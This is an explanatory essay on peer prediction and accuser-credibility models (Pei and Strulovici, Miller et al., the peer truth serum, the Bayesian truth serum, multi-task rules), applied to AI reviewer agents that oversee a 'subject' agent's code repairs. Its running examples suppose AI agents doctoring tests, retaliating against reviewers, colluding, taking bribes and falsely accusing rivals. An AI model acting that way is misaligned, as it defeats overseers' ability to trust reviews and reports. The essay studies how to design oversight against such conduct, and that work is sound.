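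Complaint rates can be misleading even when interventions become more frequent and reporters become harder to identify. In one example by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, such a change reduces the complaint rate from 70% to 30% while corruption rises from zero to 30%. The example includes both malicious reporters and interventions that hurt honest subjects. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise intervening often enough without a complaint that reporters start to complain, then raising the intervention rates with and without a complaint in proportion until complaints fall to an acceptable level.

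### Why a second accusation may add little

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows that acting only when two agents accuse the same subject can make their accusations less credible. A company worried about fabricated reports might adopt this rule because two agents are less likely than one to hold a grudge.

In their model, a potential offender can wrong several people, and each knows only whether they were wronged themselves. Suppose the repairing agent delivers separate pieces of work to two other agents and can doctor the tests for either. It gains 10 points for each agent it cheats and loses 100 if the company removes it, which happens only if both agents accuse it. A cheated agent accuses it with probability 0.5, and an agent that received honest work accuses it out of spite with probability 0.1.

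| Agents the subject cheats | Chance that both accuse | Expected loss | Gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| One | 5% | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Both | 25% | 25 | 20 | −5 |

The subject does best to cheat one agent and treat the other honestly. The victim can work this out, so it expects the other agent to accuse only 10% of the time. If the subject's removal is worth 20 points to the victim, and retaliation after a failed accusation costs it 5, an accusation yields

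0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5.

The victim therefore stays silent. If it believed the subject had cheated the other agent too, it would expect to gain 7.5 points and would accuse.

An agent that received honest work is in a better position to accuse than a real victim, because the other agent may be a victim. Suppose the subject cheats one of the two agents in 60% of cases, choosing either with equal probability. An agent that received honest work then puts a probability of 0.3/0.7, or 43%, on the other agent being a victim, and expects that agent to accuse about 27% of the time. If a grudge makes the subject's removal worth 20 points to the agent that received honest work, accusing gains it about 1.8 points, so it accuses where a real victim would not.

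These accusation rates would not last, since they are based on the assumption that half of victims accuse. Pei and Strulovici solve for rates that are consistent with everyone's incentives. Victims still accuse more often than other agents, but the difference shrinks towards zero as the punishment grows relative to the gain from an offence.

The two accusations that the rule requires are also weaker evidence than they appear. If the subject never cheats both agents, at least one of the accusations must be false. At the original rates, a pair of accusations is five times as likely when the subject has cheated one agent as when it has cheated neither, compared with 25 times as likely if it had cheated both. A company that began with even odds should therefore be 83% sure of the subject's guilt, not 96%. If victims accused only 12% of the time, it should be 55% sure.

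In *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020), the company acts whenever it is sufficiently confident that the subject committed at least one offence. The model does not assume that the company requires two accusations, but a severe punishment leads it to do so. If one accusation were sometimes enough, two would always be enough, because each accusation makes guilt more likely. A subject facing a severe punishment would then never offend. But if the company knew this, it would dismiss every accusation as false, and the subject could offend freely. In the only stable outcome, a single accusation is never enough.

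As the punishment grows, the probability of an offence rises towards the level of confidence the company requires before it acts. If accusations carry almost no information, a company that requires 90% confidence can act only if it was already nearly that sure before receiving them. According to the 2021 version of *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, lowering the threshold to 10% keeps the probability of an offence below 10%, but 90% of those punished are innocent.

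Having more potential accusers makes the problem worse. Pei and Strulovici (2024) prove in *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* that with three or more potential accusers and a severe enough punishment, the offender is punished only if all of them accuse. In the 2019 model, adding accusers makes even their combined reports less informative. Each accuser becomes more likely to accuse as their number grows, so free-riding does not explain this result.

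### When the result reverses

A single potential accuser does not have to wait for corroboration. Pei and Strulovici find that in this case, as the punishment grows, the accusation becomes more credible and the probability of an offence falls towards zero.

A milder punishment can have a similar effect with two accusers. At some intermediate levels of punishment, the company sometimes acts on a single accusation, and a second accusation raises the risk of punishment by less than the first. A subject that has cheated one agent then has little more to lose by cheating the other, so it cheats both or neither. A victim can therefore expect the other agent to be a victim too, which makes it more willing to accuse. Fewer subjects offend, but those that do cheat both agents.

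If only one agent accuses, the company can also compensate it for the retaliation it suffers. This makes reports credible again when the punishment is severe, but the subject and both agents could stage an accusation and share the compensation. Making the silent agent pay the compensation does not solve the problem, because agents would then accuse to avoid paying.

Judging each alleged offence separately removes the subject's reason to stop at one victim. In the resulting equilibrium, punishment is twice as likely after two accusations as after one. In the example, the company could remove the subject half the time after one accusation and always after two. If the agents kept accusing at the original rates, each agent the subject cheated would add 20 points to the subject's expected loss, so it would cheat neither agent.

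This rule can be hard to defend after the event. Pei and Strulovici compare two defendants, each accused of abusing two people. The first has a 49% chance of having abused each person and a 98% chance of having abused at least one. The second has a 50% chance of having abused one person and a 1% chance of having abused the other. A rule that judges each offence separately can punish the second defendant and acquit the first.

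Requiring both accusations is sometimes the better rule despite its faults, because it limits offenders to one victim. In the 2021 analysis, the best rule is the one that minimizes offences while keeping the share of punished subjects who are innocent within a set limit. Suppose that under separate judgement victims accuse three times as often as non-victims, and the punishment is very large relative to the gain. If the company accepts that half of those it punishes are innocent, separate judgement leads to about 0.35 offences per subject and the two-accusation rule to 0.5. If it accepts only one in ten, the two-accusation rule is better, with about 0.9 offences per subject compared with 1.09, though neither rule deters much.

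### Which conditions AI agents meet

Both models describe people and organizations, so what follows for AI agents is inference.

A subject can retaliate only if it can harm its reviewer later. An agent that shuts down after a single review cannot do this, but one that will later score the reviewer's work or assign tasks can give a poor score or withhold work. It may lose nothing by retaliating, and in that case the company would have to intervene almost as often after clean reports as after accusations. It would probably be easier to prevent subjects from scoring their reviewers or assigning them work.

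An intervention identifies the reporter when nothing else could have caused it. If the company reruns a repair only after its one reviewer objects, the subject knows who objected. A software company could rerun a tenth of all repairs, whether or not anyone objects, using only some computing time, whereas the British panel needed accountants. In training, the company can deduct points after a task has ended, so the subject has nothing to react to during the task. It could also test different intervention rates on thousands of tasks, but the comparison is informative only if agents know the rates or have had time to learn them.

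The danger in requiring corroboration depends on whether the accusers observed the same act. Each of Pei and Strulovici's accusers, whether a victim or a bystander, observes a separate offence, so the subject can decide how many of them have something to report. The same is true of agents that each receive different work from one subject. When several reviewers read the same repair, a reviewer that sees "bad" has reason to expect that the others did too. With the signal probabilities of the running example, two independent "bad" signals are 64 times as likely if the subject cheated as if it was honest, compared with 8 times for one. Requiring two accusations therefore makes more sense for reviewers of a single repair than for agents that each dealt with the subject separately, provided that the reviewers are not copies that make the same mistakes.

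## Scoring a report against another agent's report

When two reviewers read the same repair, what one saw is evidence of what the other saw. In the second version of the running example, where the subject cheats with probability 0.05, a reviewer sees a "bad" signal in 13.5% of cases. If the first reviewer sees one, the chance that the second does too rises to 31%. A company that cannot check accusations can use this correlation to pay for honest reports. Payment rules that do this are called *peer prediction*, and they adapt an older method of paying forecasters.

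### Paying for forecasts

Suppose an engineer will eventually find out whether the subject cheated, and the company asks the reviewer for a probability, q, that it did. The company could pay q points if the subject turns out to have cheated and 1 − q if it did not. A reviewer that saw "bad" in the first version of the example believes the probability is 2/3, so it expects

(2/3)·q + (1/3)·(1 − q) = 1/3 + q/3.

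This is largest at q = 1, so the reviewer will claim to be certain.

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment that a forecaster maximizes, on average, by stating what it actually believes. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The reviewer then expects

(2/3)·ln q + (1/3)·ln(1 − q),

which is largest at q = 2/3. An honest forecast scores −0.64 on average, a forecast of 0.5 scores −0.69 and a forecast of 0.9 scores −0.84. Claiming certainty risks an infinite loss.

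Log scores are never positive, but the company can add a constant to every score, or multiply every score by the same positive number, without changing which forecast is best. It can avoid infinite losses by using the quadratic rule. Under that rule, a forecaster that believes p and reports q on a yes-or-no question loses 2(q − p)² on average compared with reporting p, so the penalty depends only on how far the report is from the belief.

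### A second report in place of the outcome

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, apply scoring rules to cases where nobody ever learns the outcome, such as customers' ratings of products on a website. They treat each report as a forecast of someone else's report. With two reviewers of one repair, the method works as follows:

1. The first reviewer reports "bad" or "good".
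2. The company uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the second reviewer, the *peer*, is to say "bad", given the first report. In the second version of the example, the answer is 31% if the first report was "bad" and 11% if it was "good".
3. The peer reports without having seen the first report.
4. The company pays the first reviewer the log score of the forecast from step 2.

A reviewer that saw "bad" believes there is a 31% chance that an honest peer will say "bad". If it reports truthfully, the company scores it on that 31% forecast, and it expects a score of −0.62. If it reports "good", the company scores it on a forecast of 11%, and it expects −0.76. A reviewer that saw "good" expects −0.34 if it reports truthfully and −0.46 if it falsely reports "bad".

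In general, if the peer is honest, the reviewer can forecast its report but not control it, as with tomorrow's weather. A proper scoring rule gives the reviewer the highest expected reward when the company scores its true belief about that report, and the company can derive that belief only if the reviewer reports honestly. The same reasoning applies to the peer, so honesty is an equilibrium. It is not a dominant strategy, though, because if every other reviewer called all work good, a reviewer would gain nothing by calling any of it bad.

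The reviewer does not have to calculate any probabilities if it trusts the company to do so correctly. The company must know how often subjects cheat and how often each signal follows each kind of conduct. Miller and colleagues assume that everyone starts with these same beliefs and that signals are independent given the subject's conduct. They also assume that each signal leads to a different belief about the peer's report, a condition they call *stochastic relevance*. They show that this condition fails only by coincidence.

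The assumption of shared beliefs is harder to satisfy, because a reviewer may know something about the subject or its peer that the company does not. Suppose a reviewer sees that an edit to a test file is innocent but knows that its peer flags every such edit. The reviewer earns more by reporting "bad", because it can forecast the peer's report better than the company can. Miller and colleagues compare this to an employee who says what the boss is likely to think. They suggest asking reviewers for their prior beliefs before they see the work, and separately for anything else that would help predict another report.

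Both reviewers also have to be judging the same conduct. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* points out that these payments may fail when a seller can treat its customers differently. In Pei and Strulovici's model, for example, the offender spares one of its two potential victims, so one victim's bad experience makes a complaint from the other less likely.

### Why paying for agreement fails when cheating is rare

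A simpler rule gives each reviewer 1 point if the two reports match and nothing otherwise. Whether this produces honest reports depends on how common cheating is.

| Probability of cheating | Signal | Chance that an honest peer says "bad" | Expected pay for reporting "bad" | Expected pay for reporting "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | "bad" | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | "good" | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
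| 0.05 | "bad" | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | "good" | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

When the subject cheats with probability 0.2, a reviewer maximizes its expected pay by reporting what it saw. When the probability is 0.05, a reviewer that saw "bad" more than doubles its expected pay by reporting "good". It is much more suspicious after seeing "bad", but it still thinks the peer probably saw "good". With these signals, agreement payments make honest reporting the best choice only if at least one subject in seven cheats. Serious misconduct is usually rarer than that, so the payments fail in the cases the company most needs to catch.

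*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) identifies a further weakness. A reviewer usually forms an impression of how suspicious the work is, rather than seeing a plain "bad" or "good", and has to decide whether that impression is enough for an accusation. In the paper's main example, each impression is the sum of a part all reviewers notice and a part only that reviewer notices, both following a bell curve centred on zero.

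Suppose the company tells reviewers to accuse when their suspicion is above 0.1. A reviewer at 0.11 should accuse, but it sees only a 48% chance that its peer's suspicion is also above 0.1, so it reports "good" instead. If others near the threshold do the same, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13. Reviewers just above 0.13 then face the same choice, and the threshold keeps rising until nobody accuses anyone. A threshold below zero drifts the other way, until everyone accuses. Only a threshold of exactly zero is an equilibrium, and any small error starts the drift. A company looking for rare misconduct will want a threshold well above the average level of suspicion, so under this rule it should expect to end up with no accusations.

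### Correcting for how common a report is

The *peer truth serum* fixes the agreement rule by paying more for matching on a rare report. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic designed it in *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) for settings such as networks of pollution sensors, where the organizer can publish a running tally of past reports. The payment for a match is 1 divided by the report's frequency in that tally.

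In the second version of the example, "bad" has a frequency of 0.135 and "good" a frequency of 0.865. Two matching accusations therefore earn each reviewer 1/0.135, or 7.4 points, and two matching clean reports earn each 1.16. A reviewer that saw "bad" now expects

0.307 / 0.135 = 2.28

from the truth and 0.693 / 0.865 = 0.80 from hiding it. A reviewer that saw "good" expects 1.03 from the truth and 0.80 from a false accusation.

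When there are two possible reports, each rule in this section so far leads a reviewer to say "bad" if it estimates that the chance of its peer saying "bad" is above the rule's cut-off. Honest reviewers in the second version estimate this chance at 0.31 after "bad" and 0.11 after "good", so a rule produces honest reports if its cut-off falls between the two.

| Payment rule | Cut-off for reporting "bad" |
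|---|---|
| 1 point for agreement | 0.50 |
| Log score of the company's forecast | 0.19 |
| Peer truth serum | 0.135 |

The peer truth serum always uses the frequency of "bad" reports as its cut-off. That frequency is an average of what reviewers believe after "bad" and what they believe after "good", so it lies between the two beliefs whenever they differ. The company only needs to count reports to find it, and does not need to know how accurate the reviewers are or how often subjects cheat.

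Reviewers are also free to draw different conclusions from the same signal, which the method of Miller and colleagues does not allow. Faltings and colleagues call that restriction unrealistic and replace it with a weaker one. Of all the possible reports, the one that matches the reviewer's signal must gain the most in probability, relative to where it started. If P(x | s) is the chance that the peer reports x after the reviewer has seen s, the condition is

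P(s | s) / P(s) > P(x | s) / P(x)

for every report x other than s. When there are only two reports, this holds whenever reviewers' signals tend to agree. They prove that, under this condition, the peer truth serum is the only rule of its kind that works, apart from rescaled versions of itself.

A reviewer also has a reason to read the repair. It earns 1 point on average if it reports without reading, whatever it says, and 1.2 if it reads and reports truthfully. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 1 point, multiplying all payments by a little over 5 makes reading worthwhile. Miller and colleagues recommend similar scaling for their own rule.

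The weak point is that the cut-off of 0.135 is close to 0.11, the probability a reviewer who sees "good" gives to its peer saying "bad". Suppose a reviewer knows that this subject cheats 20% of the time. After seeing "good", it thinks the peer will say "bad" with probability 0.137, just above the cut-off, so it accuses a subject whose work looked fine. Under the log score it would still have told the truth. If the company's tally mistakenly puts the frequency of "bad" at 0.10, every reviewer does better to accuse. Those accusations would push the recorded frequency back up and restore the incentive to be honest, but some innocent subjects would suffer in the meantime.

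### Asking for a prediction as well

A company that knows nothing about frequencies or beliefs cannot find a payment rule that always works. In the running example, the cut-off has to lie between 0.10 and 0.15 if 1% of subjects cheat, and between 0.23 and 0.72 if half of them do, so no single cut-off works in both cases. Radanovic (2016), in *Elicitation and Aggregation of Crowd Information*, proves more generally that if agents report only what they observed, no payment rule can always make honesty strictly the best choice, even when the agents share the same beliefs. The peer truth serum gets around this by relying on the tally and on limits to what reviewers may believe. Another way is to ask each reviewer for a second piece of information.

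The psychologist Drazen Prelec took this approach in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Prelec's scoring rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. For a reviewer that gives the answer k, the score is

ln(x_k / m_k) + α·[x_bad·ln(y_bad / x_bad) + x_good·ln(y_good / x_good)].

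Here x is the actual share of reviewers that gave each answer, m is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, y is the reviewer's own prediction, and α is a positive weight that the company chooses. The first part of the score scores the answer, and the second applies the log rule again, to the prediction. This second part is zero if the prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise, so each reviewer does best by predicting what it really expects.

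Suppose many honest reviewers read one repair in the second version of the example. Those that saw "bad" predict that 31% of reports will be "bad", and those that saw "good" predict 11%. If the subject cheated, 80% of the reports are "bad" and the average prediction is 24.9%, so a "bad" report scores ln(0.80/0.249), or 1.17. If the subject did honest work, 10% of the reports are "bad" and the average prediction is 12%, so a "bad" report scores −0.18.

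A reviewer that saw "bad" thinks there is a 30% chance that the subject cheated. It expects a score of 0.22 for reporting "bad" and −0.36 for reporting "good", even though it thinks most of the other reviewers will report "good". A reviewer that saw "good" expects 0.02 for reporting "good" and −0.17 for reporting "bad". The company doesn't need to know how often subjects cheat, because the reviewers' predictions provide that information.

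The method works because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. A reviewer that saw "bad" expects more "bad" reports than its colleagues do on average, since some of them saw "good". It therefore thinks "bad" is the answer most likely to turn out more common than the group predicted. On MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page, Prelec's group lists applications to chess, medical diagnosis, judgements of art and political forecasting.

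Prelec's proof requires many respondents, but a company would rarely assign more than a few reviewers to one repair. In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a robust version for yes-or-no questions that needs only three respondents. The company raises the second reviewer's prediction if the first reviewer reports "bad" and lowers it by the same amount if the first reviewer reports "good". It then uses the quadratic rule to score the adjusted prediction against the third reviewer's report.

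Suppose the second reviewer saw "good" and predicts an 11% chance of a "bad" report. The company changes this to about 22% if the first reviewer says "bad" and to zero if it says "good". If the first reviewer saw "bad", a forecast combining both signals would be 16%, which is closer to 22% than to zero. If it saw "good", the combined forecast would be slightly over 10%, which is a little closer to zero. The quadratic rule pays more for the forecast closer to the combined one, so the first reviewer does best by telling the truth in both cases. It can know this without seeing the second reviewer's prediction, because its own "bad" signal would raise any such prediction and its "good" signal would lower it.

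Later versions handle questions with more than two answers. All of them take more effort than a single report, and they still depend on reviewers reasoning about one another in similar ways. Frongillo and colleagues also tested Witkowski and Parkes's version with finer impressions instead of plain signals. It does better than agreement payments because reviewers can settle on a stable threshold for accusing. But there is often only one such threshold, and it depends on how the impressions are distributed, so a company cannot choose how suspicious a reviewer should be before accusing.

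### Reporters with a stake in the outcome

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer cares only about its score. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* notes that people often report honestly even when they could gain by lying, but predicts that software agents that maximize their payoffs will lie in such cases.

Suppose the subject is the reviewer's rival for the next assignment, and the company removes any subject that the reviewer accuses. Removing the rival is worth 10 points to the reviewer. If the reviewer saw "good", the peer truth serum pays it 1.03 points for the truth and 0.80 for a false accusation, so it gives up only 0.23 points by lying to gain 10. To keep the reviewer honest, the company has to multiply all the payments by 10/0.23, or about 43. Two matching accusations then earn each reviewer more than 320 points, and the company pays an average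 of 52 points per report.

The peer truth serum is much better at deterring reviewers from hiding misconduct than from inventing accusations, because its cut-off is so close to what reviewers believe after seeing "good". A reviewer that saw "bad" loses 1.48 points by reporting "good" under the original payments, so a multiplier of 7 is enough to outweigh a 10-point interest in protecting a partner.

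Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, lower the payments by including the gain from each possible lie in the conditions for honesty and computing the smallest payments that satisfy them. Their example, a customer reviewing a plumber, uses the same probabilities as the first version of the running example. The customer can gain 6% of the price of the job by complaining unfairly and 2% by giving undeserved praise. The lowest payments that keep the customer honest cost 7% of the price per review, compared with 17% to 22% for payments based on the standard scoring rules.

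In the second version of the running example, the same method deters either lie when lying would gain the reviewer 10 points, and it awards an average of 19 points per report. It awards about 80 points when both reports accuse, 21 when both are clean and nothing when they disagree. These awards put the cut-off at 0.21, halfway between the reviewer's two possible beliefs, so both lies are equally hard to deter.

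The company can also reduce the gain from lying. If it removes the subject only when both reviewers accuse it, a false accusation by a reviewer that saw "good" has only an 11% chance of succeeding. The accusation is then worth about 1.1 points instead of 10, so multiplying the peer truth serum by 5 is enough, rather than by 43. The drawback is that both reviewers notice cheating only 64% of the time, while a single reviewer notices it 80% of the time. Jurca and Faltings similarly propose lowering the gain from lying by filtering out reports that are probably false.

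Bribes are harder to deter. Under the cheapest payments, a reviewer that saw "bad" gives up only 10 points by staying silent, so the subject can bribe it with 11 to avoid a fine of 40. Payments that also withstand a bribe of 40 cost the company about 38 points per report and award 214 for matching accusations. With a reward that large, the reviewer and subject can profit by staging an offence, because the peer will notice the cheating and confirm the accusation 80% of the time. The reviewer's expected pay rises from 32 points to 171, a gain of 139, while the subject loses only 30. Adding a peer therefore does not remove the conflict between deterring bribes and deterring staged offences.

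### When any stake distorts the report

Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about probability reports. In their example, a city asks experts how likely a hurricane is before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some experts have ties to construction companies, and others own property that would lose value if a barrier were built nearby. The city can use an ordinary scoring rule because it eventually learns whether a hurricane struck, but no finite budget entirely removes the distortion from these interests.

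A small lie barely reduces a reviewer's expected payment. Suppose a company asks a reviewer for the probability that a rival agent cheated, removes the rival with that probability, and later pays the reviewer by the quadratic rule multiplied by 50. If the rival's removal is worth 10 points to the reviewer, overstating the probability by z gains it 10z points and loses it only 100z², so it does best to exaggerate by 0.05. Multiplying the payments by 500 instead shrinks the exaggeration to 0.005, but no multiplier reduces it to zero.

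For a decision that moves in proportion to the experts' average forecast, Wüthrich and colleagues show that under any payment scheme the distortion can be as large as roughly

(γ / β) · (ℓ² / n),

where γ is the total size of the experts' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ measures how strongly the decision responds to their forecasts, and n is the number of experts. They also design a scheme that comes close to this limit. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, and so does doubling the number of experts if their combined interests stay the same.

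The result is better when the outside interest comes from a bribe. A construction company might promise an expert a share of whatever the city spends on barriers. It would owe that share on the whole amount, including what the city would have spent anyway. If the scoring payments are large enough, the bribe moves the forecast so little that the company loses money on it. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that with a sufficient budget, the briber gives up and the experts report truthfully.

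They add that they know of no peer-prediction model that deals with outside interests. That understates the earlier research, since Miller and colleagues had suggested scaling up payments to outweigh a conflict of interest, and Jurca and Faltings had worked out the amounts. But both solutions require the company to know the largest gain a reviewer could make by lying, and both rely on the reviewer having only a few possible signals, so that every lie costs it a definite amount.

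Real impressions vary by degree. A reviewer that finds a repair almost suspicious enough to report loses almost nothing by accusing the subject. A multiplier of 43 would therefore stop it from inventing charges against plainly honest work, but not from letting a rivalry decide borderline cases.

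## Scores built from many tasks

The rules described so far score each pair of reports on its own, so the company needs beliefs, a tally or the reviewers' own predictions to judge what a match is worth. They also give reviewers an easier way to earn than reporting honestly. Under the log score, two honest reviewers in the second version of the running example score −0.38 on average, while two that call every repair good score −0.11. Calling everything good is an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable pattern in which reports do not depend on signals. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that two reviewers of a single repair will always have such an equilibrium. If a payment rule asks only for a "bad" or "good" report and makes honesty an equilibrium, it also has an uninformative equilibrium that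 pays more than honesty does.

The company can avoid both problems if each reviewer reports on several repairs. It can then measure how often two reviewers agree when they report on different repairs, and pay them only for agreeing more often than that on the same repairs.

### Subtracting the agreement that would happen anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, designed the first rule of this kind for online platforms where many people label images or grade each other's coursework. With two reviewers and three repairs, it works as follows:

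1. Both reviewers read repairs A, B and C in separate random orders and report "bad" or "good" on each.
2. The company gives each reviewer 1 point if their reports on A match.
3. It compares the first reviewer's report on B with the second reviewer's report on C, and takes 1 point from each reviewer if those match.
4. It scores B and C in the same way, so that every report counts once in each kind of comparison.

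In the first version of the running example, honest reports on the same repair match with probability 0.792. Honest reports on different repairs match with probability 0.24² + 0.76² = 0.635, because most reports are "good". An honest reviewer therefore earns an average of 0.792 − 0.635 = 0.157 points per repair.

If both reviewers always say "good", their reports match in both comparisons, so they earn 0. If only one does so and the other is honest, their reports match 76% of the time in both comparisons, so they earn 0 on average. Accusing at random also earns 0 on average, whatever the rate.

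The company doesn't need to know how often subjects cheat or how accurate the reviewers are. Let π be the probability of cheating, and let a₁ and a₂ measure how much more often each reviewer says "bad" about a cheat than about honest work. The average award is then

2·a₁·a₂·π·(1 − π).

In the running example, both reviewers have a = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which gives 0.157 again. A reviewer that reads more carefully raises its own a and earns more in proportion, but it earns less if its peer is careless.

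Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, even if reviewers differ in skill. The only other equilibrium that pays as much is one in which both reviewers swap their answers, saying "bad" when they mean "good" and "good" when they mean "bad".

### Why rare misconduct needs larger payments

The factor π(1 − π) shrinks as cheating becomes rarer, and the award shrinks with it.

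| Probability of cheating | Reports on the same repair match | Reports on different repairs match | Average award for honesty | Multiplier if reading costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.792 | 0.635 | 0.157 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.813 | 0.766 | 0.047 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.010 | 103 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh note that the award approaches zero as one answer becomes almost certain. The company therefore needs at least a lower limit on how common cheating is to choose a multiplier.

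A multiplier does not reduce the noise. When subjects cheat 20% of the time, an honest reviewer has to report on about 50 repairs before its expected average award is two standard errors above zero. When they cheat 5% of the time, the reviewer needs nearly 300. A training algorithm would need correspondingly more cases to learn that honest reports are rewarded.

The rule also shares the peer truth serum's weakness that a reviewer loses little by inventing an accusation. Each report counts once in each kind of comparison, so a reviewer does best to accuse whenever it thinks its peer is more likely to say "bad" about this repair than about repairs in general, which is the same cut-off as the serum's. In the second version of the example, a false accusation reduces the reviewer's average award by only 0.054 points. If the accusation would remove a rival and so bring the reviewer 10 points, the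 company has to multiply the awards by about 186 to keep the reviewer honest. An honest reviewer would then earn 8.7 points per repair on average, but could gain or lose 186 points on any one repair.

### More than two possible reports

A company may want to know how serious a suspicion is. Suppose reviewers can now report "blatant", "doubtful" or "good", where the first two split the old "bad" signal into two levels. Cheating looks blatant with probability 0.6 and doubtful with probability 0.2. For honest work, these probabilities are 0.02 and 0.08.

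Shnayder and colleagues analyse such cases with a table they call the Delta matrix. Each entry is the probability that two reviewers see a given pair of signals, minus what that probability would be if their signals were unrelated. For the first version of the example, the entries are:

| | Peer saw "blatant" | Peer saw "doubtful" | Peer saw "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw "blatant" | 0.054 | 0.011 | −0.065 |
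| Saw "doubtful" | 0.011 | 0.002 | −0.013 |
| Saw "good" | −0.065 | −0.013 | 0.078 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honest reviewers earn the sum of the diagonal, about 0.13. But when a reviewer sees "doubtful", the chance that its peer saw "blatant" is further above its usual level than the chance that its peer saw "doubtful". If the peer is honest, the reviewer therefore gains by reporting "blatant" instead, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. If both reviewers call every doubtful repair blatant, each earns about 0.16.

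The *correlated agreement* rule removes this temptation by treating two reports as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive. "Blatant" and "doubtful" now match each other, so honest reviewers earn the sum of all the positive entries, about 0.16. No strategy can earn more, because the reviewers' reports only determine which entries are added up, and the largest possible sum includes every positive entry and no negative ones. A reviewer that always gives the same report earns zero, because it selects whole columns of the table and each column adds up to zero.

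Shnayder and colleagues call this property *informed truthfulness*. A rule has it if agents can't earn more under any combination of strategies than they do when all of them are honest, and if they earn strictly less whenever at least one of them ignores its signal. Other strategies that use the signal may earn as much as honesty, as exaggerating a doubtful repair does in the example.

That tie is hard to avoid when the underlying question has only two answers. If the subject either cheated or did not, and reviewers' errors are independent, each signal is more likely after cheating, more likely after honest work, or equally likely after both and so uninformative. All signals that point the same way match one another, so the rule gives reviewers no reason to distinguish between degrees of suspicion. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no rule of this type can separate such signals based only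 on which pairs are positively correlated.

The rule works better when the true answer falls on a scale, as with essays graded from one to five. A grade of two counts as matching one, two and three, while a grade of three counts as matching two, three and four, so misreporting either grade loses points. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses. Simple agreement would have been safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. Correlated agreement would have scored honest reports strictly higher than reports that merged grades for roughly half of all the questions.

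The company has to know which signals are positively correlated or estimate this from the reports. If it estimates this, it can split the repairs into two halves and use each half to decide which reports count as matching in the other half, so that no report affects the standard used to judge it. The guarantee then becomes approximate, and the number of repairs it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible signals.

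### Paying for information

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) explains why these rules work. Each rule pays reviewers according to the *mutual information* between their reports, which measures how much one report reveals about the other and is zero if the reports are unrelated.

A reviewer's report can depend on its own signal and on chance, but not on its peer's signal, which it cannot see. Altering its own signal therefore cannot make its report more informative about the peer. This is the *data processing inequality*. If the company pays for mutual information, a reviewer cannot raise its pay by garbling its signal, whatever the peer does with its own.

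There are several ways to measure mutual information. One adds up the sizes of all the entries in the Delta matrix, ignoring their signs. When there are two positively correlated reports, this total is exactly twice Dasgupta and Ghosh's award. The best-known measure, introduced by Claude Shannon, averages the logarithm of

P(x, y) / (P(x)·P(y))

over all pairs of reports x and y. This measure does distinguish "blatant" from "doubtful". It is 0.114 if both reviewers report honestly in the example, 0.098 if one of them merges the two grades and 0.083 if both do.

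But Kong and Schoenebeck warn that paying for mutual information involves some "wishful thinking", because the company would need to know the probability of every pair of reports, and it sees only one pair per repair. It can still use the idea if it finds a payment that equals the mutual information on average. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) points out that no fixed number of repairs is enough to do this exactly for Shannon's measure, because a logarithm is not a polynomial in the probabilities.

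### Honesty as a dominant strategy

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure that does not have this problem. It uses the determinant, a number calculated from a square table. With C possible reports, the rule needs 2C repairs, so four are enough for "bad" and "good". The company splits them into two halves and counts, for each half, how often each pair of reports occurred. With two possible reports, the determinant is

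(both "bad") × (both "good") − (first "bad", second "good") × (first "good", second "bad").

Each reviewer receives the product of the two determinants. For example, if each half contains one repair that both reviewers called bad and one that both called good, both determinants are 1 and the payment is 1. If a reviewer always says "good", both determinants are 0, so the payment is 0.

Suppose a reviewer reports "bad" with probability x after seeing "bad", and "good" with probability y after seeing "good". Compared with honesty, this strategy multiplies the average of each determinant by x + y − 1, and therefore multiplies the average payment by

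(x + y − 1)².

This is never more than 1, so honesty is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the peer does. A reviewer that hides half of its "bad" signals earns a quarter of what it would earn by telling the truth.

Kong's definition of *dominant truthfulness* has two parts. First, honesty must maximize an agent's average payment whatever strategies the others use. Second, honesty must pay strictly more than any strategy except a consistent relabelling of the reports, provided the agent believes that at least one peer with a correlated signal is honest. The second part rules out paying everyone a flat fee. A reviewer that always swaps "bad" and "good", for example, has x + y − 1 = −1, so it earns as much as an honest one.

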